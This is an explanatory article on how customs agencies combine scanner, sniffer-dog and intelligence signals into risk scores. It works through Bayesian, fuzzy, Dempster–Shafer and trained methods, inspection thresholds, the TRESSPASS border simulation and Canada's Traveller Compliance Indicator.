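| Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Contraband bags flagged | Clean bags flagged | Share of flagged bags with contraband |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner only | 80% | 10% | 80 | 9,990 | 0.8% |
| Dog only | 80% | 5% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| OR | 96% | 14.5% | 96 | 14,486 | 0.7% |
| AND | 64% | 0.5% | 64 | 500 | 11.4% |

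The OR rule finds 32 more bags with contraband than the AND rule, but officers have to open about 14,000 more clean ones.

Many expert-written customs systems work like an OR rule, meaning that any one rule is enough to flag a shipment. Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website, describes a customs algorithm in which an abnormal weight leads staff to check the declaration by hand, after which they may select the goods for a fuller inspection. Another rule may still flag a shipment whose weight is normal. Adding a rule to such a system can therefore create inspections but never remove any.

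Both formulas assume that the detectors are independent once the contents of the bag are fixed, meaning that the dog is as likely to alert on a bag with contraband whether or not the scanner has, and that the same is true of clean bags. If this is false, the detectors' individual rates only set limits on the result. The OR rule could find 80 to 100 of the 100 bags with contraband and would flag 10% to 15% of the clean ones. The AND rule could find 60 to 80 and flag between 0 and 4,995 clean ones. An agency that chooses AND to save staff time is therefore relying heavily on its detectors making different mistakes.

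A National Research Council comparison seems to contradict the table. Its committee simulated two detectors that found 45% and 67% of the targets on their own, and it fixed the overall false alarm rate at 20% for every method. Together, the detectors found only 42% of the targets with an OR rule but 83% with an AND rule. An OR rule collects the false alarms of both detectors, so each needs a stricter threshold to stay within the limit and misses more targets. An AND rule allows looser thresholds. The committee wrote that OR reduces false alarms but increases misses, but if the detectors' thresholds are already set, OR increases false alarms and reduces misses.

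Combining the detectors' measurements did best in that simulation, finding 92% of the targets. But only 12 of the 31 test items were targets, so the difference between 83% and 92% is one target. When the committee added random noise to the readings, OR beat AND in one of two reruns. The committee concluded that TSA should analyse its own detectors before choosing a rule, which seems right given how small the test was.

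### Multiplying likelihood ratios

OR and AND rules sort bags into two groups, while Bayes' rule gives a probability for each combination of alarms. The calculation is easiest in odds. In the example, the odds that a bag contains contraband start at 1 to 999. A detector's likelihood ratio is its hit rate divided by its false alarm rate, so the scanner's is 80 ÷ 10 = 8 and the dog's is 80 ÷ 5 = 16.

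New odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio of each indicator

Probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

After a scanner alarm, the odds that the suitcase contains contraband are 8 to 999, a probability of 0.8%. If the dog also alerts, they rise to 128 to 999, or 11.4%. If the passenger's route is also illogical, and such routes are three times as common among travellers with contraband as among others, the odds become 384 to 999, or 27.8%, so the suitcase is still probably clean despite three separate indicators.

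The absence of an alarm is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of (1 − hit rate) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate), which is about 0.22 for the scanner and 0.21 for the dog.

| Scanner | Dog | Bags with contraband | Clean bags | Probability of contraband |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alert | 64 | 500 | 11.4% |
| No alarm | Alert | 16 | 4,496 | 0.35% |
| Alarm | No alert | 16 | 9,490 | 0.17% |
| No alarm | No alert | 4 | 85,414 | 0.005% |

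If the dog does not alert to a bag that the scanner has flagged, the probability falls to 0.17%, not far above the 0.1% for a bag that nobody has examined. An OR rule would send that bag to an officer with the same priority as a bag with two alarms. With probabilities, customs can inspect the 564 bags with two alarms first, then decide how much further down the list to go based on staffing and the consequences of each kind of error.

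The method requires a likelihood ratio for every indicator, and the comparison of sources above suggests that few agencies could supply them. It also requires the indicators to be independent in the same sense as before, but indicators used at a border often aren't.

### The same evidence, counted twice

In the church experiment, handlers reported more alerts at a spot they had reason to think was marked. Suppose the dog's handler in the example can see which bags the scanner has flagged. The dog still alerts to 80% of the flagged bags that contain contraband, but the handler now reports an alert for 40% of the flagged bags that are clean, up from 5%. The dog's likelihood ratio for flagged bags therefore drops from 16 to 2.

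The odds after two alarms are now 1 to 999, times 8, times 2. That is 16 to 999, or 1.6%. In the baggage hall, 4,060 bags have two alarms, and the same 64 of them contain contraband. Officers who relied on the AND rule would open about 63 bags for each find, compared with about nine before. (An OR rule would flag exactly the same bags as before, since the scanner has already flagged every bag on which the handler got a hint.)

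Unless someone adjusts the software, it still multiplies by 16 and displays 11.4%, about seven times the true figure. Adding the illogical route raises the displayed figure to 27.8%, when the true figure is 4.6%. The dog's certificate may be accurate, because the handler did not know where the targets were during the test. The error arises because the dog's alert now partly reflects the scanner's alarm, which the calculation has already counted. If the handler reported an alert for every flagged bag, the dog would add no information and the correct figure would be 0.8%, but the software would still display 11.4%.

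Evidence can overlap without anyone giving hints. When an officer studies an X-ray image with the software's red frame on it, the officer's judgement partly repeats the software's alert. Two programs that analyse the same image may mistake the same harmless object for contraband. A flight's risk can also be counted twice. If customs scans only high-risk flights, the starting odds should already be higher for every bag on them. A "high-risk flight" indicator then adds no information, because every scanned bag has it.

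Bayes' rule can handle dependent indicators if each ratio takes account of the evidence before it:

Ratio for both alarms = scanner's ratio × dog's ratio among bags that the scanner has flagged

A Bayesian network organises such calculations. International Airport Review's *Multi-biometrics for enhanced airport access control* describes it as a graph in which each node is a variable and each link represents a conditional probability. Its identity-checking example also has nodes for the quality of each measurement, so that a blurred picture can count for less. In a baggage network, a link from the scanner to the dog would store one set of the dog's error rates for bags the scanner flagged and another for the rest.

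These extra rates are hard to obtain. Ten yes-or-no indicators have 1,024 combinations, and if any indicator might affect any other, the agency needs to know how common each combination is among both clean bags and bags with contraband. With only 100 contraband bags in the example, most combinations would never occur among them. Designers therefore leave out the links they think are weak, and each link they leave out is an independence assumption.

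*Decision-level information fusion to assess threat likelihood in shipped containers* (2009), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, combines data from several sources into a score for how likely a container is to hold a threat, and lists Bayesian networks among its keywords. The design presents the evidence to the operator in one display to shorten the review. It also uses the combined data to route containers through a series of scanning stations, whereas BAG-INTEL scans every suitcase whatever the dog has found. Routing saves scanner time but creates another form of dependence, because a later station examines only the containers that earlier results sent there, and an error rate measured on ordinary traffic may not apply to them.

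### Weighted sums

A simpler kind of score gives each indicator a weight and adds them up:

Score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Here each x is an indicator's value, for instance 1 for an alarm and 0 for none, and each w is its weight.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so the rule becomes a sum of this kind. With base-2 logarithms, the example starts at about −10 points. A scanner alarm adds 3 points, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and a dog's alert adds 4. The total of −3 means odds of 1 to 8, or about 11%, as before. A points system therefore gives the same result as Bayes' rule if the points come from measured likelihood ratios, the indicators are independent, and the absence of an alarm subtracts the right number of points.

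Experts often choose the weights. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), they compare indicators in pairs and rate how much more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (vastly more important). Suppose they judge the dog twice as important as the scanner, the scanner three times as important as outside intelligence, and the dog six times as important as outside intelligence. The weights are then 60% for the dog, 30% for the scanner and 10% for outside intelligence.

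Real answers are seldom this consistent. If the experts had given 5 for the last comparison, their answers would be slightly inconsistent, since 2 × 3 is 6. A common solution is to multiply each indicator's comparisons together, including a 1 for the comparison with itself, take the cube root (for three indicators) and scale the results to add up to 100%. This gives about 58%, 31% and 11%. AHP also includes a check for answers that contradict each other too much, which the experts should then reconsider.

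With the 60–30–10 weights, a bag with a scanner alarm and a dog's alert scores 0.9 out of 1, but by Bayes' rule its probability of containing contraband is 11.4%. The score does not account for how rare contraband is, and an officer could easily mistake it for a probability. *Integrated Model Based on Extended Fuzzy AHP and Criticality Analysis* (2020), which assessed risks in Moroccan customs, acknowledges a related limit. AHP can rank risks by importance but cannot determine whether any of them is acceptable, so the study added a separate method for that.

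A weighted sum also assumes that an indicator adds the same amount whatever the others show. If the scan leaves almost no doubt that a suitcase is full of undeclared cigarettes, but the dog does not alert and the database shows no risk, the suitcase scores only 0.3. A sensible system would need an exception for such cases. A weighted sum also gives overlapping indicators their full weight, so it double-counts evidence, as a careless use of Bayes' rule does.

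Some comparisons may be unreasonable to ask of experts. *A Multi-Objective Bayesian Approach with Dynamic Optimization (MOBADO)* (2021), a study of import controls in Spain, rejected expert weights for the aims of customs work, such as security, public health and tax collection. Choosing between these aims is a political and ethical matter, and the study argued that customs experts could not give a firm answer in writing. It is more reasonable to ask experts whether they should trust a dog or a scanner more, though this could also be measured.

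### The published BAG-INTEL algorithm

BAG-INTEL's first published algorithm draws on both probability and AHP. *Risk-based Customs' Intrusive Inspection Decision Making* limits the search to narcotics, tobacco, currency notes, gold and polymers, and proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Three sources each supply a numerical risk indicator for the bag: outside intelligence, the sniffer dog and the X-ray scan.
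2. Probability statistics provide what the paper calls the deductive part, reasoning from general rates to the individual bag.
3. AHP provides the inductive part, which brings in experience. According to CORDIS, the project collected this experience from its customs partners.
4. The algorithm aggregates the three indicators into one global risk indicator.
5. It assesses the risk of a miss and the risk of a needless search, to support the decision on whether to inspect.

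The probability that a bag contains contraband determines both the risk of a miss if officers leave it closed and the risk of a needless search if they open it. If the probability is 11.4%, those risks are 11.4% and 88.6%.

The paper's abstract gives neither the weights nor the formula that joins the two parts. If the formula is a simple sum using AHP weights, the global indicator is a ranking, and customs should not read it as a probability. If the formula multiplies probabilities, the indicators must be independent or the algorithm must correct for their overlap.

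The paper states that the algorithm uses no AI, so an auditor with the weights and the inputs could recalculate any score by hand. BAG-INTEL does use AI earlier in the process, for example in the software that recognises objects in the scan, and mistakes there carry through to the score. According to the paper, the algorithm also handles only numbers and no personal data, but the number for outside intelligence comes from passenger records and police databases.

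The test used simulated values for all three indicators. A simulation can show that the arithmetic works and how the result responds when an input changes, but not how often real dogs and scanners are wrong at the same time, because simulated indicators overlap only as much as the programmer makes them. If the programmer generates them independently, the test will not detect an algorithm that double-counts evidence.

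The abstract doesn't mention the officer, who is the fourth source in Martel Innovate's account. The officer could enter an observation that changes the score, or decide whether to accept the finished score. If officers do both, their opinion counts in the score and again in the decision, and they may take a score raised by their own observation as confirmation of their hunch.

The National Research Council favoured giving human observers a formal way to enter what they notice. An employee at a metal detector might see unusual nervousness and enter a code, which would not trigger action by itself but could in combination with other weak signs. The committee required that the observer do better than chance and that the system combine the observation correctly with independent sources. An observer who does better than chance can still contribute very little. With the 54% accuracy that GAO reported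 for spotting deception, an officer's suspicion has a likelihood ratio of 54 ÷ 46, or about 1.2, and would raise the two-alarm figure from 11.4% to only 13.1%. An officer who reads X-ray images well would presumably contribute much more, but only if the image is not already marked with the software's result.

### Dempster–Shafer belief functions

Bayes' rule requires a likelihood ratio even for an impression that nobody has tested. Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, allows for a stated degree of ignorance. Each source has a total mass of 1, divided among "contraband", "clean" and "either", and the mass on "either" represents that ignorance.

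Suppose a scanner alarm puts 0.5 on contraband and 0.5 on either, and an officer's impression puts 0.3 on contraband and 0.7 on either. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to whatever the two have in common:

m(A) = sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C), for all B and C whose overlap is A, ÷ (1 − K)

K is the sum of the products in which the sources contradict each other, such as contraband from one and clean from the other. The rule discards these products and scales up the rest. Nothing conflicts here, so K is 0. The product of the two "either" masses is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the remaining 0.65 goes to contraband. The result is a range from a belief of 0.65 (the mass that supports contraband) to a plausibility of 1 (the mass that does not rule it out). An officer can see from a wide range that the evidence is thin, which a single probability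 cannot show.

The 0.65 belief does not reflect how rare contraband is. If the system adds the base rate as a third source, with 0.001 on contraband and 0.999 on clean, the belief drops to about 0.003. Reading 0.65 as the probability of contraband would therefore overstate the risk by a factor of more than 200.

Dempster's rule also needs independent sources. Entering the scanner's alarm twice would raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.75 without any new evidence. The rule can also give badly wrong results when sources conflict, as Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy sets, showed with a medical example. In a baggage version, a suitcase contains drugs, tobacco or neither. The scanner result gives 0.99 to drugs and 0.01 to neither, while the dog's result gives 0.99 to tobacco and 0.01 to neither. "Neither" is the only possibility that both results support, with a product of 0.0001. The rule discards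 everything else and scales this up to 1, so the bag is cleared even though each source gave 0.99 to a form of contraband.

The problem arises partly because the list of possibilities leaves out a suitcase with both drugs and tobacco. Designers can also assign some of each source's mass to "either", which prevents the extreme result, or send bags with a high conflict value K straight to an officer. They would need to decide this beforehand, because the final score does not show the conflict.

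### Fuzzy rules

Experts tend to explain their reasoning in phrases such as "if the scan looks bad and the route is risky, open it". Fuzzy logic turns such phrases into calculations. It replaces a sharp cut-off with a degree of membership between 0 and 1, so a scan can be 0.75 "bad". *Using Fuzzy Logic Algorithms and Growing Hierarchical Self-Organizing Maps* (Morales, Onieva and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual three steps: convert the inputs to fuzzy values, apply the rules, and convert the result back into a decision.

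By a common convention, "and" takes the lower of two values and "not" subtracts a value from 1. If a suitcase's scan is rated 0.75 for "bad" and its route 0.4 for "risky", on a scale from 0 to 1, then "the scan is bad and the route is risky" has a value of 0.4, and "the route is not risky" has a value of 0.6.

| Rule | Strength for this suitcase | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Scan bad and route risky | 0.4 | 90 |
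| Scan bad and route not risky | 0.6 | 50 |
| Scan not bad | 0.25 | 10 |

One way of getting back to a single number is to average the risk levels, weighted by the strength of each rule:

(0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.25 × 10) ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.25) = about 55

The score changes gradually with the inputs, and officers can read the rules and argue about them. But a score of 55 does not mean a 55% chance of contraband, and the method depends on the experts choosing the membership curves, rules and risk levels well.

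Fuzzy "and" and "or" treat repeated evidence differently from Bayes' rule. "And" takes the lower of two scores and "or" takes the higher, so entering the same 0.4 twice still gives 0.4, and this step does not double-count the evidence. But two independent indicators at 0.4 also give 0.4, so the result does not reflect corroboration, which is much of what customs wants from a second detector.

Morales and colleagues applied the method to containers in a port. Their inputs were a change in the container's weight, a radio tag reading that indicates whether someone may have opened it, an X-ray reading, and a security index that reflects the reliability of the country of origin, shipper and terminal. Weight became a practical input after July 2016, when international rules began to require verified weights for full containers. The system sends suspicious containers to manual inspection and probably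 suspicious ones to an X-ray scan, and lets the rest continue. Scanning the probably suspicious containers instead of inspecting them manually saves a lot of work, because a manual inspection takes several hours.

The team compared the fuzzy rules with a self-organising map, a type of neural network that groups similar containers without anyone labelling them first. They reported potential for both but used generated data and simulated X-ray readings. As with BAG-INTEL's algorithm, the results don't show how the system would perform on real traffic.

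BAG-INTEL also has a fuzzy component. CORDIS lists a separate project paper on estimating the contraband risk of flight routes from expert knowledge, past experience and several sources of information. If a route's fuzzy risk level later feeds into the bag's score, it first has to be converted into a likelihood ratio. For a level of 0.4, for example, customs has to count how often routes at that level occur among travellers with and without contraband.

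### Models trained on past inspections

An agency with good records can let a program find the weights. Logistic regression, a standard method, uses the same form as the points system above:

log odds of contraband = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The program sets b to the values that best fit the results of earlier inspections. If the dog often alerts to the same bags as the scanner, the program gives the dog less weight, even if no one has noticed the overlap. The simplest version still gives the dog one weight for all bags, a compromise between its ratio of 2 on bags the scanner flagged and 16 on the others. For the dog's weight to differ between the two cases, the modeller has to add a term for both alarms occurring together.

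Risk scoring appeals to customs agencies largely because it could reduce the time spent on fruitless inspections. *Inspecting less to inspect better* reports that officers in Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal generally found fraud in fewer than 3% of inspections, and proposes risk-scoring methods already common in banking.

In Spain, experts maintain more than 1,200 rules that send import declarations to one of three channels, for immediate clearance, a check of documents or a physical inspection. *A Multi-Objective Bayesian Approach with Dynamic Optimization (MOBADO)* tested an alternative that learns from results. For each characteristic of a declaration, such as the type of goods or the country of origin, it keeps a running estimate:

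Estimated precision = violations found so far ÷ inspections so far

In the study's toy example, customs has inspected a product from one country once and found drugs, which gives a precision of 100%. Across all countries, customs has found 25 violations in 61 inspections of the same product, or 41%. The country-specific estimate fits the new shipment more closely but rests on one inspection.

Real records are just as sparse. Spanish declarations in 2019 contained 131,854 combinations of product and country. Customs had inspected 44,111 of these and found violations in 5,320, or about 4% of all combinations. If the exporter is added as a third characteristic, only about one combination in 10,000 has a recorded violation. Records for suitcases would probably be even sparser, because suitcases have no product code.

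The study found that its method could more than double the precision of inspections and free almost half of the staff. However, Spanish inspectors may also examine goods that the system has not selected. Any violations they find count towards precision, but the extra inspections do not, so three violations found for one ordered inspection give a precision of 300%. A comparison between two systems could therefore partly reflect what inspectors did on their own initiative.

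Every trained model relies on future cases resembling the ones it was trained on. For example, moving the sniffer dog from after the scanner to before it would change how the two alarms relate, and the old weights would no longer fit. The training records also cover only the cases officers chose to inspect, which biases the model.

Models that combine images with other data need records containing both, and these are scarce. *Cross-Border e-Commerce Customs Risk Management* (2026) explored linking X-ray images of parcels to digital product information in a pilot with ten packages of textiles and toys. A pilot of this size can reveal practical problems, but ten packages are far too few to train a model.

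CORDIS lists among BAG-INTEL's objectives demonstrating that its "smart risk engine" can learn by itself. If it does, the published aggregation algorithm would stay fixed while the knowledge it uses changed with officers' feedback, and customs would have to keep old versions of that knowledge to explain old scores.

### How certain the inputs are

All these methods treat estimated numbers as if they were known. In the worked example, the dog's false alarm rate is exactly 5%. If tests had only narrowed it down to between 2% and 10%, the dog's likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 40 down to 8, and the probability after two alarms anywhere from 24% down to 6%. Displaying "11.4%" suggests far more precision than the evidence supports.

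The National Research Council called in 2007 for common measures of uncertainty for all data inputs, along with validated error rates for security systems. Common measures are important because a supplier's confidence score, a dog's pass mark and an analyst's "high risk" can't be compared until each is expressed as an error rate with a margin of error. Otherwise, a fusion formula tends to favour the source with the highest reported confidence, so an overstated 0.99 moves the result more than an accurate 0.7.

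Oak Ridge's container design and BAG-INTEL's algorithm both combine several sources into one risk figure, and they depend on validated error rates. Rates validated in a laboratory would only be a start. The committee attributed the failure of many fusion projects to attempts to move systems straight from the laboratory into the field. It recommended introducing fusion in stages, at a test site or selected airports, and correcting each stage before extending it.

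## From a score to an inspection: thresholds, order and staff

Customs needs more than a probability of 11.4% to decide whether to open a suitcase. It also has to weigh the burden of an inspection against the harm from a missed bag, and it can open the suitcase only if someone is free to inspect it.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that a bag contains contraband, C the cost of inspecting it and L the loss if the contraband gets through. C includes the traveller's delay and loss of privacy as well as the officer's time. Opening the bag costs C whatever is inside. Leaving it closed costs L if it contains contraband and nothing if it doesn't, which is p × L on average. Customs should therefore open the bag when:

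p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

If a miss does as much harm as 20 inspections, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. Customs should then open a suitcase with two alarms, which has an estimated 11.4% probability of a find. But if the dog's handler could see which bags the scanner had flagged, the true probability after two alarms is only 1.6%, and the suitcase should stay closed. Software that still displayed 11.4% would recommend opening it, and customs would carry out about 63 inspections for each find, although preventing a miss justifies only 20.

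The table shows how harmful a miss would have to be to justify opening each group of bags when the handler cannot see the scanner's result.

| Alarms | Bags | Bags with contraband | Probability | Open if a miss is worse than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner and dog | 564 | 64 | 11.4% | 9 inspections |
| Dog only | 4,512 | 16 | 0.35% | 282 inspections |
| Scanner only | 9,506 | 16 | 0.17% | 594 inspections |
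| Neither | 85,418 | 4 | 0.005% | about 21,000 inspections |

Customs should open the same 564 bags if a miss is anywhere between 9 and 282 times as bad as an inspection, so two officials who put the ratio at 20 and 200 would make the same choice. With more indicators, there would be more groups with smaller gaps between them, and the exact ratio would matter more.

The rule assumes that officers find whatever is in the bags they open. The National Research Council warned that this is surprisingly difficult, and that screeners who saw a possible threat on the scanner's image often failed to find the same item in the bag. If officers find only a share d of the contraband in opened bags, the threshold becomes C ÷ (d × L). If d is 70%, the threshold rises from 5% to 7.1%. The threshold should be lower if the prospect of an inspection discourages smuggling, because even an inspection that finds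 nothing then has some value.

The loss also depends on the goods. Suppose one suitcase has an 11% chance of containing undeclared cigarettes, and missing them does as much harm as five inspections. The average loss from leaving it closed is 0.55 inspections, so customs should not open it. Another suitcase has a 1% chance of containing a gun, and missing that does as much harm as 500 inspections. The average loss from leaving it closed is 5 inspections, so customs should open it, even though it is much less likely to contain contraband. Ranking the suitcases by a single probability for all contraband would wrongly put the first one ahead.

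### Who chooses the ratio

Economists can estimate parts of the cost ratio, such as lost duty and officers' wages. But no measurement can settle how many innocent people's luggage officers should search to stop one gun. This is a policy decision that ministers, legislators or agency heads should make openly.

An engineer who sets a threshold may judge how bad a miss is compared with a needless search without noticing. In the original example, the scanner's lower threshold caught 20 more bags with contraband than the higher one, but led to about 400 needless searches for each extra bag caught. Anyone who chooses the lower threshold and has officers open every flagged bag is treating a miss as at least 400 times as bad as a needless search.

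The European Union also faces the question of which level of government should decide. TRESSPASS, an EU-funded project that ran from 2018 to 2021, designed a system of risk-based border control, in which the check depends on what the authorities know about each traveller. Its *White paper on standardisation for risk based border crossing points* (2022) sets out two options for the future. The European Commission could fix a maximum "residual risk" (the risk that remains after the checks) for each threat and let countries choose how to stay below it. Or each country could set its own maximum for some or all threats, and the others would adapt their checks where necessary. National limits would affect neighbouring countries because people can travel between most EU countries without further border checks.

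A limit on residual risk can conflict with a cost ratio. Opening only the 564 bags with two alarms misses 36 bags with contraband. If the limit were 30, officers would also have to open about 1,700 of the bags that only the dog alerted to, to find six more. At a cost ratio of 1 to 20, those six finds would justify only 120 inspections.

Agencies also set targets for how often inspections should succeed. In its *2026 to 2027 Departmental Plan*, the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) aims for at least 18% of examinations of targeted travellers to produce a result, and at least 3% for targeted commercial goods. These targets are averages, so readers cannot infer the agency's threshold from them. An agency could meet the 18% target even if it examined some people whose risk was far lower, or if it examined only the most obvious cases and missed many others.

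### With staff for 600 inspections

Suppose customs can open only 600 of the 100,000 bags. If officers open the 564 bags with two alarms, they find contraband in 64. They would find it in only about five if they instead opened 600 bags chosen at random from those the scanner flagged.

That leaves 36 inspections. The next bags on the list are those that only the dog flagged, and opening 36 of them would give about a one-in-eight chance of finding anything. At a ratio of 1 to 20 this is not worthwhile, though customs could use the spare time for random inspections, which help reveal what the system misses.

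The same ranking shows what more staff would achieve. An agency that could open only 300 bags would find one more bag with contraband for about every nine extra inspections. Once it could open all 564, finding another would take about 282 more inspections. Beyond that point, improving the detector would probably be a better investment than adding officers.

Overlapping evidence does more harm when staff are scarce. If the handler can see the scanner's flags, officers have to choose 600 bags from the 4,060 with two alarms. With the same detectors and the same effort, they find contraband in about nine bags instead of 64.

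Customs has to decide on each suitcase within minutes, before all 100,000 bags have arrived and can be ranked, so it needs a threshold based on past traffic. It can adjust this threshold if the queue grows. The working threshold is the higher of the one from the cost ratio and the one staff can keep up with. If staffing always determines the threshold, the agency is leaving bags closed that it should open under its own policy, and it can report how many when it asks for more officers.

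Freight inspection capacity is limited. In September 2025, a CBSA vice-president told a parliamentary committee that the agency examines around 1% to 2% of containers (CBSA, 2025). The agency had also placed two scanners in Toronto-area rail yards to check at random for stolen vehicles, and 6,500 scans that year had found none. In 2024, it intercepted 2,277 stolen vehicles across the country, largely through police referrals and intelligence. The comparison is not quite fair, since few stolen vehicles may have passed through those yards, but it shows how little random scanning can find when the target is rare.

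### Cheap checks first

In the example so far, every bag goes past both the scanner and the dog. A sequential design saves work by using the second check only where the first leaves doubt. If the dog sniffed only the 10,070 bags that the scanner had flagged, customs would get the same 564 bags and the same 64 finds, and the dog would sniff 90% fewer bags.

The best order depends on the cost of each check and on how many bags it removes from the queue. For two checks that would end with the same bags, the first should be the one with the lower value of:

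Cost of the check ÷ share of bags it clears

The scanner clears about 90% of bags and the dog about 95%, so the scanner should go first if a sniff costs at least 6% more than a scan.

But in this design, the second check cannot catch anything the first one misses. The scanner misses 20 of the 100 bags with contraband, and the dog never checks them. Designers therefore usually set the first check to miss very little and accept many false alarms. The National Research Council sketched a system for detecting explosives in which a CT scanner checked every bag and raised an alarm on 30% of them, a figure based on field tests. Other machines, chosen by the type of alarm, would then re-examine most of the flagged bags. Staff would open only the bags whose alarms remained unresolved.

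A check that is good at raising alarms may be a poor choice for cancelling them. The committee's example was trace detection, which tests a bag for explosive residue. A positive result is useful, but nobody had measured how often a bag containing explosives has no residue on the outside, so the committee thought it risky to clear a flagged bag on a negative result.

If the dog comes second, the handler also knows that the scanner has flagged every bag that arrives. This is the same hint that produced 4,060 double alarms in the example. Customs could mix in enough unflagged bags that the handler cannot guess which ones the scanner flagged. BAG-INTEL avoids the problem by putting the dog first, but the dog then has to sniff every bag.

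Customs can also vary how it uses a single machine. By 2007, at least two models of CT scanner could change their sensitivity from one bag to the next, according to the National Research Council. An airport could encode a passenger's risk score on the baggage tag, and the scanner would use a higher sensitivity for the bags of higher-risk passengers. The council's committee expected few passengers to have high scores, so the extra false alarms should hardly slow the system.

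The scanner's two settings in the original example show the benefit of using the more sensitive one only for higher-risk passengers. The less sensitive setting has a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 2%, and the more sensitive one has 80% and 10%. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 bags belong to higher-risk passengers, and 20 of those bags contain contraband. Using the more sensitive setting for these bags alone catches four more with contraband and flags about 160 more clean ones, or 40 for each extra find. Using it for everyone flags 400 more clean bags for each extra find.

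The saving depends on the passenger scores being right. An innocent traveller with a high score would be five times as likely as others to trigger a false alarm, perhaps on every trip. The fusion software also has to account for which setting the scanner used. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 30 at the less sensitive setting and 8 at the more sensitive one, so treating the two alarms alike would overstate the risk for passengers who already have high scores.

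### Simulated borders: TRESSPASS

Few agencies can experiment with a whole border crossing, so researchers have used simulations. In *Design, Simulation and Performance Evaluation of a Risk-Based Border Management System* (2023), the TRESSPASS team modelled passport control at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport. The model covers travellers but not cargo, and each simulated traveller has good or bad intent, so the team knew which ones should have been stopped.

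The team compared two designs. In the rule-based design, a border guard interviews every traveller. In the risk-based design, travellers register at a kiosk and the system sorts them into four groups: trusted, neutral, suspicious and unknown. Trusted and neutral travellers go straight to an automatic gate, except for some the system picks at random. Suspicious and unknown travellers see a guard. The unknown group includes anyone who has declined to share personal data.

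With the same number of guards, the risk-based border could handle more travellers while keeping the average wait to about a minute. But with 15 kiosks, having more than six guards made no difference, because queues formed at the kiosks once arrivals passed about 1,040 an hour. The team suggested letting people register by phone before they reach the airport.

Much of the benefit came with only 30% of travellers agreeing to the risk assessment, which cut false alarms by 29%, the average wait by 80% and the queues for guards by 84%. False alarms fell roughly in line with the share who agreed, because a guard cannot wrongly stop someone who never reaches the desk. The much larger fall in waiting is typical of a queue near capacity, where a modest cut in arrivals can remove most of the delay, so a border with spare guards would gain less.

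The findings on detection are much weaker, because they follow from the assumptions. The simulated guards caught 97% of the people they should have stopped, and in most runs the risk assessment sent every such person to a guard, so the overall detection rate was also about 97%. Adding random checks did not improve it, because nobody with bad intent was left among the low-risk travellers. Because public data were lacking, the team also assumed that guards perform equally well whether or not the system has marked a traveller as suspicious.

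A simple formula shows what happens when the risk assessment makes mistakes:

Overall detection = (s + (1 − s) × r) × g

Suppose the assessment sends 80% of people with bad intent to a guard, and the system also picks 10% of the travellers rated low-risk at random. If guards catch 97% of the people with bad intent they interview, the overall detection rate is about 80%, compared with 97% if they interviewed everyone. Even perfect guards could not catch more than 82%, because the other 18% would never meet one.

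The comparison changes if guards are much less effective than the team assumed. If a hurried guard who interviews everyone catches 30% of dangerous travellers, while a guard with fewer travellers and better information catches 50%, the risk-based border detects 41%, more than the border that checks everyone. The case for risk-based checks therefore depends on how many dangerous travellers the assessment wrongly clears and how much better guards do with more time, neither of which the simulation measured. The team did test a 1% error in the risk assessment and acknowledged that such errors offset gains from better interviews.

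Earlier models, reviewed in the same paper, focused on dividing a fixed budget. McLay, Lee and Jacobson (2010) modelled airport screening as a sequence of decisions in which each check updates a passenger's risk before the next. Such models showed that risk information can make screening more effective within a budget. The TRESSPASS team objected that the 2010 model did not account for what happens when more passengers arrive than the checkpoint can handle. The team included queues in its own model but assumed that the risk assessment was nearly perfect.

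The risk-based design would also require a change in European rules, which in 2023 did not allow lighter checks for low-risk travellers. According to TRESSPASS, countries could use risk information only to make checks stricter.

### Canada's Traveller Compliance Indicator

Canada's border agency, CBSA, has been piloting a risk score it developed in-house, the Traveller Compliance Indicator (TCI), at six land crossings since 2023, according to CP24's *Border agency expands use of tool to identify ‘higher-risk travellers’*. It plans to introduce the tool at all land crossings by late 2027. CIC News' *Travellers to Canada face AI screening* (2025) adds that airports and seaports are to follow, and that the government has not disclosed the six pilot locations.

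The tool gives each traveller a "compliance score" based on five years of traveller data, according to Moving2Canada's *Canada is rolling out an AI system at the border*. Its inputs include travel history, vehicle details and the type of identification, according to a summary of news reports by the immigration law firm Fragomen. The officer at the booth gets a real-time summary of data the agency already holds in several systems, and the tool flags people at higher risk of breaking border rules. The officer then decides whether to refer the traveller for secondary inspection.

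CBSA does not appear to have published the scale of the score or the threshold for a flag, so outsiders cannot work out the relative weight the tool gives to missed violations and false alarms. About 42 million travellers entered Canada by road in 2025, according to CBSA, so even a low false alarm rate would affect many people. If the tool wrongly flagged 1% of them and officers acted on every flag, they would refer about 420,000 compliant travellers a year, or an average of roughly ten a day at each of the 117 land crossings.

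The agency expects the opposite effect. According to CP24, agency spokesperson Luke Reimer told CTV News that the TCI should reduce the number of referrals that find nothing and help officers process compliant travellers faster. Development cost about C$15.3 million, and Reimer put the running costs at about C$700,000 a year once the tool is in full use. The running costs come to less than two cents per road traveller, so a small saving in staff time would cover them.

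Ebrahim Bagheri, a University of Toronto professor who works on responsible AI, raised two objections in the same report. A tool trained on past records can learn the biases in them and repeat them on a larger scale. Officers may also defer to the score even though the decision is formally theirs. Reimer replied that the agency would monitor the tool's performance across different groups and keep working to reduce bias. Bagheri thought this was not enough, since developers have usually already removed the biases they can see, and called for independent scrutiny.

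The agency may also find monitoring difficult. The CBSA's *Evaluation of travellers processing through a GBA+ lens*, an earlier internal study of how border processing affects different groups, found that the agency kept demographic data in separate systems, which made it hard to calculate how often examinations of each group produced a result. Unless CBSA has since connected these records, it cannot easily tell whether the TCI sends more innocent people from some groups to secondary inspection than from others.

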